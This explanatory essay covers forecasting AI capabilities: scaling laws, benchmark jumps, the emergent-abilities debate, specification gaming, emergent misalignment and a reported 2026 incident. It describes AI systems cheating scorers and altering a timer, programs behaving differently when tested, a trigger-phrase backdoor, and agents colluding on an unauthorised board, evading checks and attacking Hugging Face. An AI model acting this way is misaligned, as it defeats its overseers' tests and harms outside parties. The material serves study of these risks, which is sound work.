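OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used scaling laws to accurately predict the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

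However, the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in a single skill may barely affect it. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is part of the answer to a sum, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1 as it learns arithmetic. This lowers its overall loss by only about 0.00003.

### An index that rises steadily

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single capability index. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It rose from 137 in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

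Epoch's trend line, fitted to records up to June 2026, gives about 165 for early September, with a 90% prediction interval from 162 to 171. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out that month, and Epoch scored it at 167. The forecast was successful but not very precise, because the nine-point interval covers nearly eight months of progress.

The earlier trend also gave no sign of the break that began the steady rate. Models without reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year, and extending their trend to June 2026 gives 144, about 19 points too low. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024 and estimated the rates at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. A trend or scaling law holds for a particular way of building models, and a forecaster can't use it to predict when somebody will find a better way.

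A high index score doesn't guarantee good work outside the benchmarks either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks that the group's staff do. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the group's standard for an employee.

### A benchmark that jumped

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Six months later, the best score was above 60% on a like-for-like comparison.

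| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3, same test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 161 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 162 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 167 | 62.7% |

The way the index works explains part of the jump. Epoch AI relates the index to each benchmark through an S-shaped curve, which is steep for some benchmarks and shallow for others, so a steady rise in general ability can produce a sudden rise on one test. For example, a model with an index of 160 might score 50% on two hypothetical benchmarks, one with a steep curve and one with a shallow curve. Moving from 155 to 165 might then raise the score from 8% to 92% on the steep one, but only from 38% to 62% on the shallow one.

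Knowing a model's exact index would not have been enough to predict its ARC-AGI-3 score well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are about half a point apart on the index, yet one scored nearly four times as high as the other on ARC-AGI-3.

The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The figures in the table come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared this 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled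 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with Sol in July.

Even within the Standard harness, Astra's score varied erratically with the amount of reasoning. It was 35% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% with a little and 62.7% with the most. The benchmark's designers had also wrongly expected AI systems to need more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

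### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, when adding three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. This definition differs from weak emergence, which concerns whether a system's behaviour can be derived by any method shorter than simulating it.

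In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that such jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *x*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *x*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
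|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Between the first row and the third, the model's accuracy per token less than doubles, but its success rate rises more than 350-fold. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a test of 200 questions has an 82% chance of recording no successes, which would lead the researchers to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

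The same arithmetic fits the addition example rather well. If the answer has four digits, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95% per digit. The largest model is also about 13 times the size of the middle one, which is only about twice the size of the smallest. Allowing for those gaps, accuracy per digit improved no faster at the end than at the beginning. (Real digits aren't independent, because of carrying, so this is only a rough check.)

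Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. By choosing a suitable score, they also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, but the jumps still matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong character may not run. Forecasting when a model will become useful, or dangerous, at a task requires predicting the all-or-nothing score. A smooth measure helps only if the forecaster also knows what success rate a given value implies.

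### Later work on the dispute

A smooth measure can also improve when a model gets no better at the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, makes this argument about the Brier score, one of the measures Schaeffer and colleagues used. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each equally often correct, a model that is always certain of option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model does better than chance at picking the right answer.

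Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their training loss fell below a certain threshold, and that this threshold remained when performance was scored with continuous measures. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Because scaling laws predict the loss, a developer who knew the threshold could predict when the ability would appear. But someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it, so the method is least useful for abilities that no model has yet.

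*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise treats the choice of score as partly a question of what it means to master a task. It also reports the view of Lu and colleagues that many supposedly separate abilities come from in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), combined with memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, a forecaster needs to track one general skill instead of hundreds of specific ones.

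Memorised answers also complicate prediction. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that training data from the Internet may include questions that researchers later use as tests. A larger model may then score well because it has memorised more, and the score alone can't show whether this is the reason.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described emergent abilities as among the most interesting effects of scale, but their suddenness as contested. OpenAI's results with GPT-4 suggest why the disagreement persists. The company successfully predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But on a task about judging past decisions, earlier models had got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

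### What emergence should mean for a language model

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) report in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed by *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) use "emergence" to mean the sudden appearance of an ability. They think the word should be used as it is in physics, where an emergent property such as air pressure lets people describe a system with far fewer variables and still predict it. A sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. For example, a program may suddenly start working when a programmer adds the last missing line, but nobody would call that emergence.

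Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems whose order comes from simple parts from systems that take in order from a complex environment. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its atoms are arranged. A language model has billions of individually adjusted weights and was trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so a new skill may simply be something it learned. They therefore want evidence from inside the network that it has formed a simpler description of its task and uses it.

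Krakauer and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence promising but incomplete, partly because a later study described the internal model as a large collection of rules of thumb rather than a compact representation of the game.

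This definition is stricter than the usual one and more useful for prediction. If a network uses a compact description, people who find it can predict the network's behaviour from it, which they can't do from a jump on a graph. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules predict some automata in much the same way.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that language models have many capabilities, as a calculator does, but haven't shown intelligence, which they define as doing more with less. Some of the evidence has changed since they wrote. ARC Prize reports that Astra condensed unfamiliar games into its own shorthand, which recorded the objects, rules and planned moves. This shorthand looks a lot like a simpler description that the system uses, but it appears in Astra's notes and doesn't show how the network works inside.

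### Meeting the score and missing the intent

Predicting an action is harder than predicting an ability, because a system may have several ways to reach a goal and choose one that nobody considered. Researchers who evolve programs have known this for decades. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for their best anecdotes and chose from 90 submissions. In many of them, evolution found a solution that satisfied the score and defeated its purpose:

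- A system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked whether the output was in order, so the repaired program returned an empty list.
- Another system evolved controllers to stop landing aircraft gently. It found that an enormous braking force overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as almost no force at all.
- Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed the faster ones, but the programs evolved to recognise the test and not copy themselves during it.

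Ofria then made the test's inputs look like those of the normal environment. The programs evolved to use the abilities that raised their speed only some of the time, so some programs still passed the test. The Z80 programs that checked a register to distinguish a test from an interaction behaved similarly.

Trained models fail in this way too. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. In one run, it altered the timer that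 measured how fast its program ran.

The cause is similar in both kinds of system. The score is a proxy for what people want, and a strong search, with or without a population, will find cases where the two differ. Unlike Ofria's programs, which had no concept of a test, a modern model can read about its test and reason about it in words. The programs reached their trick through many generations of blind mutation, but an agent can devise a new one within a single task.

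People can predict the general kind of an AI system's failure with some confidence, but rarely the specific trick, because a designer who had thought of it would usually have written a different test.

### Narrow training with broad effects

AI systems can behave in surprising ways even when doing so doesn't raise any score. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight questions selected to show the effect, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over people or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

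Control experiments help to locate the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security lesson. The flaws alone weren't enough, and the apparent intention behind them seems to have mattered. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

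A plausible explanation is that the weights that make a model write insecure code also affect its behaviour elsewhere, so gradient descent changes both kinds of behaviour together. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found support for this. They compared the network's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, and the changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on test questions. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong examples.

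Zhang and colleagues could use the internal activity that a question produced before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. They already knew that narrow fine-tuning could cause misalignment, so they weren't predicting the effect from scratch. But their result suggests that the damage, which looks random from outside, varies between questions in a pattern that developers could learn to recognise.

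### The agents that organised themselves

These examples each concern a single model. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

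The trouble started with agents whose tasks were impossible, which the people who built the test hadn't intended. These agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Others joined, and the board developed something like an organisation:

- One agent became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed parts of them on.
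- Agents adopted conventions for claiming ownership of shared resources, vetoing actions and calling a halt, although they sometimes ignored these and fell into conflict.
- Some acted as recruiters and persuaded agents that were running out of budget to try risky experiments. An agent that agreed would probably fail its own task, but the others would learn from the result.

The attack grew out of this project. The agents seem to have wanted information about how the scorer worked more than the answers. Over 90% of 533 agents that had already been using the board for some hours soon joined in. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject dishonest solutions, so they spent much of their effort evading a check that OpenAI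 hadn't included.

One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident had surprised her, although she studies such risks for a living. There had been some warning, however. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. METR didn't investigate that use, and it relied on AI systems to read most of the records. It warns that these systems are often unreliable, so its smaller figures are approximate.

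Very little of this was evolution. The agents differed from one another, but they didn't reproduce; OpenAI launched them in batches. Reinforcement learning had probably made them more persistent in pursuing a score, but METR's investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour.

The case for evolution is better for the ideas on the board. Agents copied techniques from one another, altered them and used some more than others, and a later agent took over the first organiser's project and its notes. That gives variation, a form of heredity and possibly selection, much as in human culture. But nobody has traced which versions descended from which, or shown that the successful ones spread because they worked. Agents also designed the changes and assigned work to one another, so planning explains much of the result. The incident fits self-organisation better, as long as the term allows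 for parts that can plan, because the organisation arose from the agents' dealings with one another and nobody outside designed it.

### Finding the source of a surprise

An experimenter can often tell where a surprise came from by changing one thing and running the system again. If a different score removes the behaviour, selection or training on the score was responsible. A score that compared the output with the input would have ruled out the empty list, and one that rewarded finishing the race would have ruled out the circling boat. If isolating the agents removes the behaviour, it came from interaction. METR judged that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's results alone, and some of its experiments needed one agent to fail while others watched. The aim of fooling the scorer didn't come from interaction, because agents had it before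 they found the board.

If a result is no longer surprising once the same answers are rescored, the surprise came from how they were scored. Measurement explains a large part of the emergent abilities that researchers reported in 2022. On ARC-AGI-3, it explains the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but not the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, which happened under the same conditions.

Emergent misalignment doesn't belong in any of these groups, because the fine-tuning examples contained no reward for hostile answers, the model was acting alone, and the change appeared under ordinary questioning. It came from the way a network generalises from its training, which researchers understand much less well than bad scores.

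Testing models individually can miss unexpected behaviour that arises when they interact. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when its usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement on this test, but Müller and colleagues' warning about rare failures still applies. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents would overstep. In July, a single agent's message board drew in the other agents.
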